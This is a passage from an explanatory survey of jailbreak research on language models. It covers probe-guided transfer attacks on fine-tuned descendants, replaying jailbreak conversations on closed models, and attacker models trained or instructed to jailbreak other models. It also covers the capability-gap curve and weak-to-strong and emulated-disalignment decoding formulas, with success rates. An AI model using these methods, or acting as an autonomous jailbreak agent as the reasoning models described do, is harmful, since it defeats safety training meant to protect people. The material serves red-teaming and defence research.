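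Next they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict from the parent's activity on a prompt whether the prompt would also work on a descendant. They tested it on a descendant that had not been used to train it. For Llama 2 7B, the probe was right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the 15th layer onwards. This held even when the test descendant had learned school mathematics and none of the surrogates had.

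The probe also gives the attacker something to aim for. For each surrogate m, it supplies a direction uₘ in the parent's internal activity that separates prompts that transfer from prompts that don't. Another probe supplies a direction u that separates prompts that jailbreak the parent from those that fail. For a harmful request x₀ and an altered version x, the attack scores

S(x) = (h(x) − h(x₀)) · u + λ × average over m of (h(x) − h(x₀)) · uₘ

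and averages this over the layers where the probes are accurate. Here h is the parent's internal activity and λ sets how much weight transfer gets. The first term rewards a prompt for getting past the parent's refusals, and the second rewards it for doing so in a way that is likely to survive fine-tuning. The program then makes small random edits to a collection of candidate prompts and keeps the ones that score best.

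The table covers 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published. Each figure is an average over five descendants, of which two were fine-tuned on general instructions, two on coding and one on mathematics. A prompt counts as a success only if it works on both the parent and the descendant. The third column shows the best competing attack that doesn't use the target, and the fourth shows the best of two attacks that Tan and colleagues ran with full access to the target's weights.

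| Parent | GCG on the parent | Best rival without access to the target | Best rival with full access | Probe-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 40.2% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 26.2% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 36.8% | 47.0% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 53.8% | 82.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 65.6% | 89.4% | 86.2% |
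| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 42.6% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 39.6% | 70.8% | 87.4% | 85.6% |

The probe-guided attack succeeded 62.6% to 89.0% of the time, compared with 9.4% to 39.6% for GCG run on the parent. But GCG is a weak baseline. The probe-guided attack's gain over the best other attack without access to the target ranges from 39 percentage points on Llama 3 8B to only 10 on DeepSeek 7B.

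On four of the parents, an attack developed without access to the target beat attacks that used the target's weights (fourth column). This mostly shows that the older attacks were weak, because an attacker with full access could run the probe-guided search directly on the target and should do at least as well.

The probe-guided attack does better than GCG partly because it jailbreaks the parents more often and partly because a larger share of its successful prompts transfer. It succeeded 87% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 96% on Llama 3 8B, and comparing these figures with the table suggests that about four-fifths of the prompts that worked on a parent also worked on its descendants. GCG succeeded 45% of the time on Llama 2 and 34% on Llama 3, and only about half of its successful Llama 2 prompts and a third of its successful Llama 3 prompts transferred. An attacker who uses GCG to test whether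 a parent endangers its descendants would therefore underestimate the danger.

The attack still worked after most of the changes Tan and colleagues made to the target. Running the target at lower numerical precision or watermarking its output made little difference. Further training on human preferences, which developers often use to improve safety, lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. The attack also needed few surrogates. On one descendant of Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 59% of the time with one surrogate and 67% with three. The surrogates didn't have to be trained for the target's task. An attack on a coding model did about equally well whether or not one of the surrogates was trained to code.

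Most of these tests used models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues also tested smaller models, down to 1.1 billion, and two with 70 billion. Success rates ranged from 58% to 85% on the smaller models and from 52% to 64% on the 70-billion-parameter ones. They fine-tuned the two largest models only with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and so keeps the descendant close to its parent. Nobody has shown that the attack works as well on a large model after full fine-tuning. All the parent models date from 2024 or earlier.

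In the main experiments, each descendant was fine-tuned with only one pass through a public dataset, and it still refused almost all plain harmful requests afterwards. A company that trains its model for much longer, or adds its own safety training, might end up with a model that differs more from its parent. However, Tan and colleagues varied the length of training on one small model and saw no clear effect. They also propose a defence in which the company secretly rearranges the parent's internals before fine-tuning.

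A larger gap is that Tan and colleagues did not test a classifier that detects harmful requests or answers, which a careful company would put around its model. They did try a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text, but it stopped nothing because their prompts read fairly normally. The success rates in the table therefore apply to the model without external safeguards.

### How much does kinship contribute?

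Tan and colleagues also prepared prompts on one parent and tried them on descendants of another. Success was usually highest when the parent matched, so knowing the target's parent helps an attacker choose a surrogate, but many mismatched pairs still had success rates above 60%. The gap was largest for prompts prepared on Llama 2 13B, which worked 62% of the time on a descendant of that model and about 37% of the time, on average, on descendants of the others. In one case, prompts prepared on Qwen 7B worked better on a descendant of DeepSeek 7B than on a descendant of Qwen 7B.

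Experiments on newer models show similar results. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) used a search that needs no access to a model's internals. A helper model writes an imaginary conversation in which the assistant has already been cooperating, and ends it with a harmful request. A judge scores the target's reply from 0 to 5, and the helper uses the highest-scoring conversations so far as examples for the next one. A score of 4 means the reply gives nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow after a little more work. The figures below count scores of 4 or 5 as successes.

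A copy helps this search in a different way, by letting the attacker fail in private. The team allowed up to 100 attempts for each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b never complied when asked directly, but it gave a harmful answer to 40% of the requests within ten attempts and to 90% within 100. Making that many attempts on a closed service would give its owner many chances to notice. An attacker with her own copy can search there first and send the closed service only the conversations that worked.

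The team then took conversations that had worked on one open model and replayed them on three others. The percentages are how often the replayed conversations succeeded.

| Prepared on | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

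The two gpt-oss models belong to the same family, and each was more vulnerable to conversations prepared on the other than to those prepared on Qwen or Llama. Conversations from gpt-oss-20b worked on gpt-oss-120b 24% of the time, compared with 2% for those from Qwen and 6% for those from Llama. The gap was larger when gpt-oss-20b was the target. Conversations from gpt-oss-120b worked on it 72% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen and 8% for Llama.

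Attack strength could also explain the difference. The two gpt-oss models were the hardest to jailbreak in this study, averaged over all the attacks tried, so a conversation that gets past one of them may simply be stronger than one that gets past Qwen or Llama. Angell and colleagues found that strength matters too. But strength alone doesn't fit the table very well. Conversations from gpt-oss-120b worked more often on its sibling than on Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was easier to jailbreak overall. They also worked less often on Qwen and Llama than conversations from the smaller gpt-oss model did. So kinship probably accounts for some of the difference, though an experiment with one pair of siblings can't show how much.

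### Transfer to closed models

The evidence for kinship is weaker for closed models. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 conversations that had earned the maximum score on gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to five closed models through their public services, so the conversations had to get past any filters those services ran.

| Closed model | Developer | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 | Full refusals |
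|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 90% | 27.5% | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 70% | 17.5% | 4 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 70% | 22.5% | 2 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 15% | 5% | 25 of 40 |

GPT-5 and Gemini were equally vulnerable, with 28 of the 40 conversations working on each, even though GPT-5 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b. If a shared origin were decisive, GPT-5 should have been more vulnerable. The high figure for GPT-4o mini could reflect its shared origin or, equally, the weaker defences of an older and smaller model. The clearest difference is between Anthropic's models and the rest. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute it to Anthropic's safety training, but an outsider can't tell how much comes from training and how much from filters.

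To better test whether it matters that two models come from the same company, researchers could prepare attacks on open models from several companies and see whether each attack worked best on closed models from the same company. This study used only one source for its attacks on closed models, and it didn't include Google's open Gemma models, which might be closer stand-ins for Gemini. With 40 conversations, each success changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

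The absolute figures may be too high. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, the same model on which the team had prepared the conversations. Its scores were used to select the 40 best conversations, and it then graded the closed models' answers. If it tends to overrate a certain kind of answer, the selection would favour conversations that produce it. This probably affects the comparison between closed models less, since the same judge graded them all.

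Even so, the results show that an attacker can prepare a working jailbreak for some closed models without querying them first, though it succeeds less often than one optimised on the target directly. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues cite an attack of the latter kind, called Jargon, that succeeded at least 90% of the time on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All five closed models in the table now have successors, which may respond differently.

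Wu and colleagues tested transfer to less closely related models. They used a single fixed surrogate, Qwen2.5 14B, against other models from 13 families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, and describe the transfer as "nontrivial". Few of these targets had any known connection to Qwen, so a surrogate can be useful even when the attacker knows nothing about which models the target was derived from.

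### What does unlocking add?

Neither of the two main transfer attacks above used an unlocked copy. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned their surrogates only on ordinary data, and the surrogates kept refusing. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues ran their search against gpt-oss-120b with its safety training in place. In both cases, the attacker benefited from practising on a model that resembled the target or was at least as hard to persuade.

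An unlocked copy can also provide the target answer for the search. GCG's usual target is a stock opening in which the model agrees to help, but a model can agree and still refuse a sentence later, and the opening may not be one it would naturally use. A better target is the answer the model would have given if it hadn't refused, which an unlocked copy can generate.

In their experiments with optimised jailbreaks, Angell and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the surrogate and recorded the unlocked version's answers to the harmful requests. They then searched for prompts that would make the guarded version of the same surrogate give those answers. In the GCG formula, y comes from the unlocked version and θ from the guarded one. The attacker needs both versions, which are easy to get if she has the weights.

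The experiment compared surrogates before and after distillation and used answers from an unlocked version in both cases. The improvement therefore comes from greater similarity to the target, and the results don't show how much the unlocked version helped. Isolating the effect of unlocking would require running the same search on the same surrogate twice, once with a stock opening and once with the unlocked model's answer.

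The nearest substitute is Tan and colleagues' test of IRIS, one of their baselines and the attack on which Angell and colleagues modelled their method. IRIS also uses the refusal direction to guide a GCG-style search. Averaged over the eight parents in the table, it succeeded on 26.7% of attempts against the descendants, compared with 21.9% for GCG. It did better than GCG on six parents and slightly worse on the other two. The five-point gain is only a rough guide to the value of unlocking, because IRIS differs from GCG in more than the answer it aims for. The probe-guided attack averaged 75.9% on the same targets without an unlocked model.

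## Can an unlocked model talk a guarded one into complying?

An attacker can also leave the persuading to a second language model, as Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues did with their imaginary conversations. Attacks of this kind need three models. The attacking model A receives a goal g, which is the harmful request it has to get answered, and writes a message x. The target T replies with y. A judge J then scores how fully the reply meets the goal:

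xₜ ~ A(g, everything so far), yₜ ~ T(xₜ), sₜ = J(g, yₜ)

The loop runs until the score s is high enough or the attempts run out. In PAIR, one of the first attacks of this kind, the target sees only the latest prompt. In other versions the target sees the whole conversation, so the attacking model can open with small talk and escalate slowly.

The loop doesn't require the target's weights. The attacking model can be unrelated to the target, as long as it is persuasive and doesn't refuse the task.

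### Is the attacking model willing?

Safety-trained models often refuse to write jailbreaks, since helping someone extract weapon instructions is itself a harmful request. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, tried to train Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B to write jailbreaks by rewarding it for each success. When they trained it directly against a guarded target, the model frequently refused to write any prompts, so it never earned a reward and learned nothing. A little fine-tuning against refusal got it to start writing them. This obstacle is small for someone with open weights, because any of the usual ways of unlocking a model will remove it.

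Some models will try to jailbreak other models without being unlocked first. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) instructed four reasoning models, which plan at length before they answer, to jailbreak whichever model they were talking to. Each held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, covering 70 harmful requests. Three judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5, with 5 meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

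DeepSeek-R1 drew a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 63 of the 70 requests. Grok 3 Mini did so on 61, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 and Qwen3 235B on only 9. When the team made the same requests directly, even the most compliant target gave top-scoring answers to only 3. The paper's headline success rate of 97% is less informative because it counts a request as answered if any of the 36 pairings of attacking model and target succeeded.

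Safety training still sometimes interfered with the attacks. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had achieved a jailbreak, cited ethical constraints and withdrew, though by then the attacker had the answer. Qwen3 235B sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. It also often told the target which tactics it was about to use. Unlocking the models might stop the withdrawals and perhaps the confusion about roles, but revealing tactics to the target looks more like a lack of skill. Researchers have to stop all the candidate models from refusing before they can find out what makes one a skilled attacker.

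### Do abler models make better attackers?

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, unlocked 22 models and used them as attackers. ("Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, from many model families and sizes, with four attack methods that imitate human red-teamers. Each attacker worked on the first 50 harmful behaviours in HarmBench, and the team kept its best result from up to 25 attempts. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam that Hossain and colleagues used to check unlocked copies for damage.

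Models with higher exam scores were better attackers. Attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. Social science scores correlated more strongly with attacking skill than scores in any other subject on the exam.

The last result suggests that a good attacker needs to understand people more than it needs technical knowledge. This fits the conversations that Hagendorff and colleagues collected, in which the attacking models used flattery or built rapport in about 85% of cases and claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%. But a model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others, so the exam scores alone can't show that social understanding makes the attacks succeed.

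### The capability-gap curve

Panfilov and colleagues summarise the first two results in a formula. It uses log-odds, which stretch a percentage into a scale without a floor or ceiling:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 90% becomes 2.20. If a is the attacking model's exam score and t is the target's, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t)

which is negative when the target is abler. The predicted success rate is then

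logit(ASR) = k × δ + b

The slope k determines how much the gap matters. In the paper's summary curve it is 1.73, so each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. The intercept b determines how often the attack succeeds when the two scores are equal, so it reflects how easy a particular target is to jailbreak. It varies by target but is usually positive, with a median of about 1.2 when a few outliers are excluded.

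The table applies the formula with k = 1.73 and b = 1.2. It is only an illustration, because it combines a summary slope with a median intercept, and any real target may not match both.

| Attacking model's score | Target's score | Gap δ | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | +0.90 | 94% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 77% |
| 85% | 90% | −0.46 | 60% |
| 62% | 80% | −0.90 | 41% |

An attacker equal to its target is therefore dangerous, at least with 25 attempts. The predictions depend heavily on the intercept. Against a more resistant target with an intercept of 0, the success rate would be 50% at equal scores and about 17% in the last row.

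The attacking model doesn't need to be related to its target, but a copy has the advantage of starting with the target's own exam score. If unlocking did no damage and both models scored 80%, the copy's predicted success against the original would be 77%. If the copy's score fell by the average losses that Halloran measured, its predicted success would drop to about 55% after jailbreak-tuning and 73% after direction removal. Jailbreak-tuning could lower actual success further, because it did the most harm to the ability to follow instructions, and an attacking model has to follow its instructions for a whole conversation.

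### How far can the curve be trusted?

The formula uses an exam score to represent both skill at persuading and skill at resisting persuasion. The first use is easier to justify. Panfilov and colleagues tested many attacking models against each target, whose safety training stayed the same, so differences in that training can't explain why the more capable attackers did better.

Newer models tend to have both higher scores and more safety training, and either could be the reason they are harder to jailbreak. Early Llama models are harder to jailbreak than their modest scores would predict, which suggests that safety training accounts for much of their resistance. Hagendorff and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Llama 3.1 70B, the oldest of their targets apart from GPT-4o, gave top-scoring answers to 23 of the 70 requests, compared with 63 for the newer and more capable DeepSeek-V3.

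Claude 4 Sonnet gave top-scoring answers to only 2 requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them to 50. Based on the curve's slope, a target that scores 80% on the exam would have to score about 98% for ability alone to give it that much more protection. The two models were much closer in ability than that, so most of the difference must come from how their developers trained them to refuse. Exam scores also don't easily explain the gap between Anthropic's models and GPT-5 in the previous section.

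The curve is thus a better guide to which attacking models threaten a given target than to which targets are safe. Even for that purpose, it is weakest on closed models, which matter most to an attacker who already has open weights. Panfilov and colleagues tried only two of their four methods on closed targets, and for the closed reasoning models, the capability gap accounted for only 29% to 47% of the variation in success. The paper's first version was titled *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). The revised version uses the word "trends", which suits the evidence better than "laws".

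The targets also date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since begun to train models against automated attackers, and a target trained on thousands of persuasive conversations may have a much lower intercept than its predecessors, and possibly a different slope.

### What if the attacker is a few months behind?

Epoch AI found that open models lag behind closed ones by about four months on average, so an attacker's unlocked open model is usually slightly less capable than the newest closed model. If her model scores 85% and the target 90%, the curve still predicts a success rate of about 60% against a target of median sturdiness with no external safeguards.

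An attacker's chances improve the longer a model stays in service, because the model's ability is fixed while the open models available to attack it keep improving. Against a target that scores 80%, predicted success rises from 41% to 77% as the best available attacking model's score rises from 62% to 80%. Open models need a few months to catch up, and a company may offer its older and cheaper models for longer than that. A safety test that used the best attacking model available at release would by then be out of date.

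Human red-teamers' ability stays roughly constant while the models they test improve. Panfilov and colleagues warn that ordinary prompt-writing may stop working once the models are more capable than the people testing them. A developer that relied on human testers alone could then mistake their failure to break a model for evidence that it is safe.

These projections are less reliable near the top of the exam. On the log-odds scale, the step from 90% to just under 96% is as large as the step from 62% to 80%, so a few ambiguous or wrongly marked questions at that level can shift the gap considerably. Epoch AI's four-month figure is also for general capability, and open models might be closer or further behind in persuasion.

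### Attackers trained for the job

Panfilov and colleagues' attacking models had only the persuasive skill they gained from ordinary training. By 2026, researchers were training models specifically to write jailbreaks.

Training of this kind has an awkward start. A guarded target refuses nearly all of the attacking model's early prompts, and if every prompt earns a score of zero, the training has no way to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Burzyński and colleagues got round this with corrupted copies of the target. They first fine-tuned the target to stop refusing. Calling the original weights W₀ and the change ΔW, they then made a series of copies with weights

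Wₖ = W₀ + (k/K) × ΔW, for k = K, K − 1, …, 0

The first copy has the whole change and rarely refuses. Each later copy has less of the change and refuses more, and the last is the original model. The attacking model starts with the first copy, which is the easiest, and moves to the next once its average score is high enough. The team calls this a "curriculum of models".

They trained Qwen3.5 9B in this way against two larger targets, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The first experiment used requests about chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs that a lightly unlocked but untrained Qwen had failed to get answered in thousands of attempts. After training on one request at a time, the average success rate per attempt ranged from under 1% to 50% on Gemma and from 26% to 61% on gpt-oss-120b. Gemma's top rate fell to 34% when it could reason before answering, and some training runs against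 Gemma never succeeded. Training directly against the original produced no successes on Gemma and worked for only one of the four requests on gpt-oss-120b.

In a second experiment, the team trained each attacking model on eight requests at once and tested it on 39 others. They compared the curriculum with direct training and with an older method called PRBO, which samples answers from an unlocked version of the target, then adjusts the reward based on how likely the original model was to give those answers. The table shows average success per attempt on the 39 new requests.

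| Target | Direct training | Curriculum | PRBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 44.2% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 54.3% | 62.8% |

PRBO had almost completely failed on single requests, often because the attacking model kept refusing the task. In a follow-up on one request, an unlocked attacking model stopped refusing, but only one of three training runs produced a working jailbreak.

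The table also shows when a corrupted copy of the target helps. Both methods that used one did far better than direct training against Gemma, but direct training did about as well as the curriculum against gpt-oss-120b. Burzyński and colleagues think a mixture of easier and harder requests may itself act as a curriculum, because the attacking model can learn on the easier ones.

These results neither confirm nor refute the capability-gap curve, because the experiments didn't measure the gap. Parameter counts, here 9 billion and 120 billion, don't reliably indicate it, since a recent small model can match an older large one on exams. The success rates also aren't directly comparable. Panfilov and colleagues counted the best of up to 25 attempts, while Burzyński and colleagues counted single attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would succeed at least once in 25 about 93% of the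 time, if the attempts were independent. Burzyński and colleagues also used a strict judge that gave no credit for a merely cooperative answer, but the judge was gpt-oss-120b, which was also one of the targets.

The experiments show that training can take a model from no successes in thousands of attempts to succeeding on a third or half of them, with little change in its general knowledge, so an exam score can't predict the improvement. The curve may still describe attacker models that rely on instructions alone, but a developer should treat its figures for weaker models as a low estimate of what they could do after training.

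*GPT-Red* (2026) gives another reason for this. It describes an attacking model trained by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. The attacker had non-trivial success against every model it trained against. One attack it invented was to write text that resembles the defender's private reasoning. The researchers compared it with human red-teamers and with leading models that had only been told to attack, on a test where instructions are hidden in material that an AI agent reads. GPT-5.5, one of the models not trained to attack, did significantly better when it could try its attacks on the defender as it worked. Its general ability was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from practice and feedback.

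An attacker who has a copy of the target can give her model this kind of practice in private. If the target is closed and she trains her model against an open relative instead, how closely the two models are related could matter again, because her model may learn weaknesses that only the relative has.

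## Can a small unlocked model steer a larger one while it writes?

If an attacker can see a model's probabilities as it writes and choose each word for it, she can change those probabilities directly instead of writing a persuasive prompt. She can use a small, unlocked model related to the original to work out the changes.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can write. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program that runs the model then picks a token, usually at random from among the likely ones, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This choice happens outside the model's weights, so whoever runs the program controls it.

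### The weak-to-strong formula

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, run three models side by side. One is the large model they want to jailbreak, one is a small safe model from the same family, and one is an unlocked copy of the small model. All three read the request and the answer so far. For each possible next token y, the attack computes

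P_new(y) = (1/Z) × P_large(y) × (P_unlocked(y) / P_safe(y))^α

Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and α sets how strongly the small models influence them. The two small models differ only in the unlocking, so the ratio of their probabilities for a token is above 1 if unlocking made that token more likely and below 1 if it made it less likely.

The table works through a vocabulary of three tokens, with α = 1.

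| | Refusal | Compliant opening | Another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Small safe model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Small unlocked model | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Ratio, unlocked to safe | 0.0625 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Large model × ratio | 0.056 | 0.425 | 0.050 |
| After rescaling | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

The chance of a refusal falls from 90% to 11%, although the large model's weights are unchanged. Raising α to 1.5 would bring the probability of the compliant opening to 95%.

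### Why the push fades

To see where safe and unlocked models disagree, Zhao and colleagues had an unlocked Llama 2 7B answer harmful questions. At each position in the answer, they gave a safe model the same text so far and compared the two models' probabilities, P and Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

This measure is zero when the models agree completely. Its average over 500 answers was high at the start and fell as the answers went on. Even at the start, the models shared about half of their ten most likely tokens, and this overlap later rose above 60%.

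This fits the argument of Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), that safety training mostly affects an answer's first few tokens. After those, the two small models assign nearly the same probabilities, so their ratio is close to 1 and the formula barely changes the large model's probabilities. The rest of the answer therefore comes largely from the large model and its own knowledge. Suppose the large model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the small safe model gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the small unlocked model gives them 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. The formula then produces 0.72, 0.19 and 0.09.

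The same effect appears when the small model is the safe one. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) mixed a small safe model's probabilities into those of models with little or no safety training, to make them refuse. On Llama 3.1 8B, mixing for the first three tokens raised refusals on AdvBench from 30% to 93%, and mixing for more tokens added little. But with six mixed tokens, a DeepSeek maths model began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway, so the researchers had to mix for 20.

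If a large model's safety training reached further into the answer, the model might return to refusing once the small model's influence faded. Developers can extend safety training in this way. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed harmful text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method.

### How well it worked

Zhao and colleagues attacked five chat models of 13 to 70 billion parameters by steering them with small models of 7 billion. The table shows their results on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated a random 30% of the answers for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. The paper reports no separate score for a small unlocked Vicuna.

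| Target | Success without attack | Success with attack | Harmfulness, small unlocked model | Harmfulness, attacked target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3% | 99.4% | 3.47 | 3.84 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2% | 99.2% | 3.47 | 4.07 |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0% | 100% | – | 4.23 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 67.7% | 99.2% | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 100% | 3.87 | 4.54 |

On a second set of 100 requests, MaliciousInstruct, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on every target.

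These success rates overstate how well the attack works. An answer counted as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, and three of the five target models gave such answers most of the time without any attack. On Llama 2 13B, just trying 20 settings for the randomness of word choice and keeping the best answer succeeded 94% of the time, but GPT-4 rated those answers only 2.43 for harmfulness.

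The harmfulness ratings are better evidence. The attacked models' answers scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than the small unlocked models' own answers. They also weren't copies of those answers. The attacked Llama models' AdvBench answers scored only about 0.17 against the small model's on BLEU, which measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1.

The amount of added computation depends on how much smaller the two extra models are than the target. Running two 7-billion-parameter models alongside a 70-billion-parameter target adds about 20%. Two 1.3-billion-parameter models add only 3.7%, and the attack still succeeded on 74% of AdvBench requests with them. Against a 13-billion-parameter target, however, two 7-billion-parameter models more than double the computation.

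The small model needs to be properly unlocked. When Zhao and colleagues instead used the base model, which had no chat or safety training, the success rate on the two Llama targets fell to between 35% and 40%.

Results on newer models are mixed. Zhao and colleagues report over 95% success on Llama 3 70B, with a pair of 8-billion-parameter models on the MaliciousInstruct requests. But Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, found that the original method's success rate stayed below 30% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

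### A correction that survives small numbers

Lu and colleagues explain why the formula works and why it can fail. They treat each model as a forecaster. The small unlocked model forecasts what a model would write before safety training, and the small safe model forecasts what the guarded large model will write. The difference between the two forecasts estimates what safety training did, and the attacker uses it to correct the large model. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, the multiplication in the weak-to-strong formula, with α = 1, is the best possible correction when forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome.

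The weakness is in the division. If the safe model gives a token one chance in a million and the unlocked model gives it one in ten thousand, the formula makes the token a hundred times likelier, although both numbers may be little more than noise. Scoring forecasts by squared error leads to a different rule, which adds the difference between the small models instead of multiplying by their ratio. It is more stable but often too timid. Lu and colleagues combine the two:

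P_new(y) = P_large(y) × P_unlocked(y) / P_safe(y), where P_unlocked(y) < P_safe(y)

P_new(y) = P_large(y) + ε × (P_unlocked(y) − P_safe(y)), otherwise

with ε chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rule multiplies to push a token down and adds to push one up. In the three-token example it gives 0.06, 0.89 and 0.05.

Using this rule to steer gpt-oss-120b with the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model and an unlocked version of it succeeded about as often as using the small unlocked model alone. The attacker already has the small model, so she benefits only if the large model's answers are better.

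Steering can be tested on maths problems because their answers are either right or wrong. Lu and colleagues steered a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained to refuse maths problems. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, one that refuses maths and one that doesn't. The table shows the share of 300 problems that each model solved at three levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

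| Level | Small model that answers maths | Large model, steered | Large model without the refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 61% | 79% | 70% |
| 3 | 37% | 55% | 52% |
| 5 (hardest) | 10% | 19% | 22% |

The steered model did far better than the small one and about as well as the large model would have done if it had never learned to refuse. This is the best evidence that steering preserves a large model's ability. However, the large model had learned to refuse through light fine-tuning, and a developer's full safety training may be harder to reverse this cleanly.

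The large model doesn't always contribute so much. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) had used the same arithmetic for a benign purpose, to make large base models behave like trained assistants. Steering with a 7-billion-parameter pair closed 88% of the gap between the base Llama 2 70B and its official chat version. But a 13-billion-parameter model steered with a 7-billion-parameter coding specialist passed 66% of the tests on one coding benchmark, while the specialist alone passed 69%. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that a larger model's general knowledge adds little once the small one has specialised. An attacker whose small model had trained heavily on her subject might likewise gain little from steering a bigger one.

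### Turning safety training around

Emulated disalignment uses similar arithmetic but needs no unlocked model at all. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, start from two models that developers often publish together, a base model and its safety-trained version. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities,

r(y) = log P_aligned(y) − log P_base(y)

works as a safety score. It is high for text that safety training encouraged and low for text that it discouraged. Training the base model to make this score as low as possible would produce a harmful model. Zhou and colleagues show that sampling from the following formula approximates the result without any training:

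P_new(y) ∝ P_base(y)^(1+α) / P_aligned(y)^α

Here the text comes mainly from the base model, and the safety-trained model shows which way to avoid.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four model families. Compared with simply telling the base model to be malicious, it raised the share of harmful answers from 15–27% to 27–58%. Half of the test questions were harmless, but the method often made the answers to those harmful too. For example, a question about Thanksgiving turkeys drew a hateful rant. Much of the measured harm was therefore abuse, which is of little use to someone who wants instructions.

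More surprisingly, they found that safer models became more harmful when reversed. They trained models from one base at seven strengths of safety training, then reversed each one. An invented example shows why. The base model gives a refusal a probability of 0.40, a compliant opening 0.40 and another word 0.20, and α is 1.

| | Refusal | Compliant opening | Another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light safety training | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
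| The same, reversed | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Heavy safety training | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The same, reversed | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.19 |

The formula divides by the safety-trained model's probabilities, so the lower the probability that model gives a token, the more the division promotes it. Stronger safety training therefore helps an attacker who reverses it, because it distinguishes harmful text more clearly.

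The pattern did not hold at the strongest setting, where the reversed models gave short, less harmful answers. Setting α too high also backfired. In one test, Llama 2 printed rows of asterisks when α was raised to 1.

### What access the attacker needs

In their basic form, both methods need the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every step. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking also needs the large model to continue from whichever token the attacker picks. Anyone running an open-weight model can meet both requirements. The models must also share a vocabulary, as those in the same family usually do, because the methods multiply the probabilities of matching tokens.

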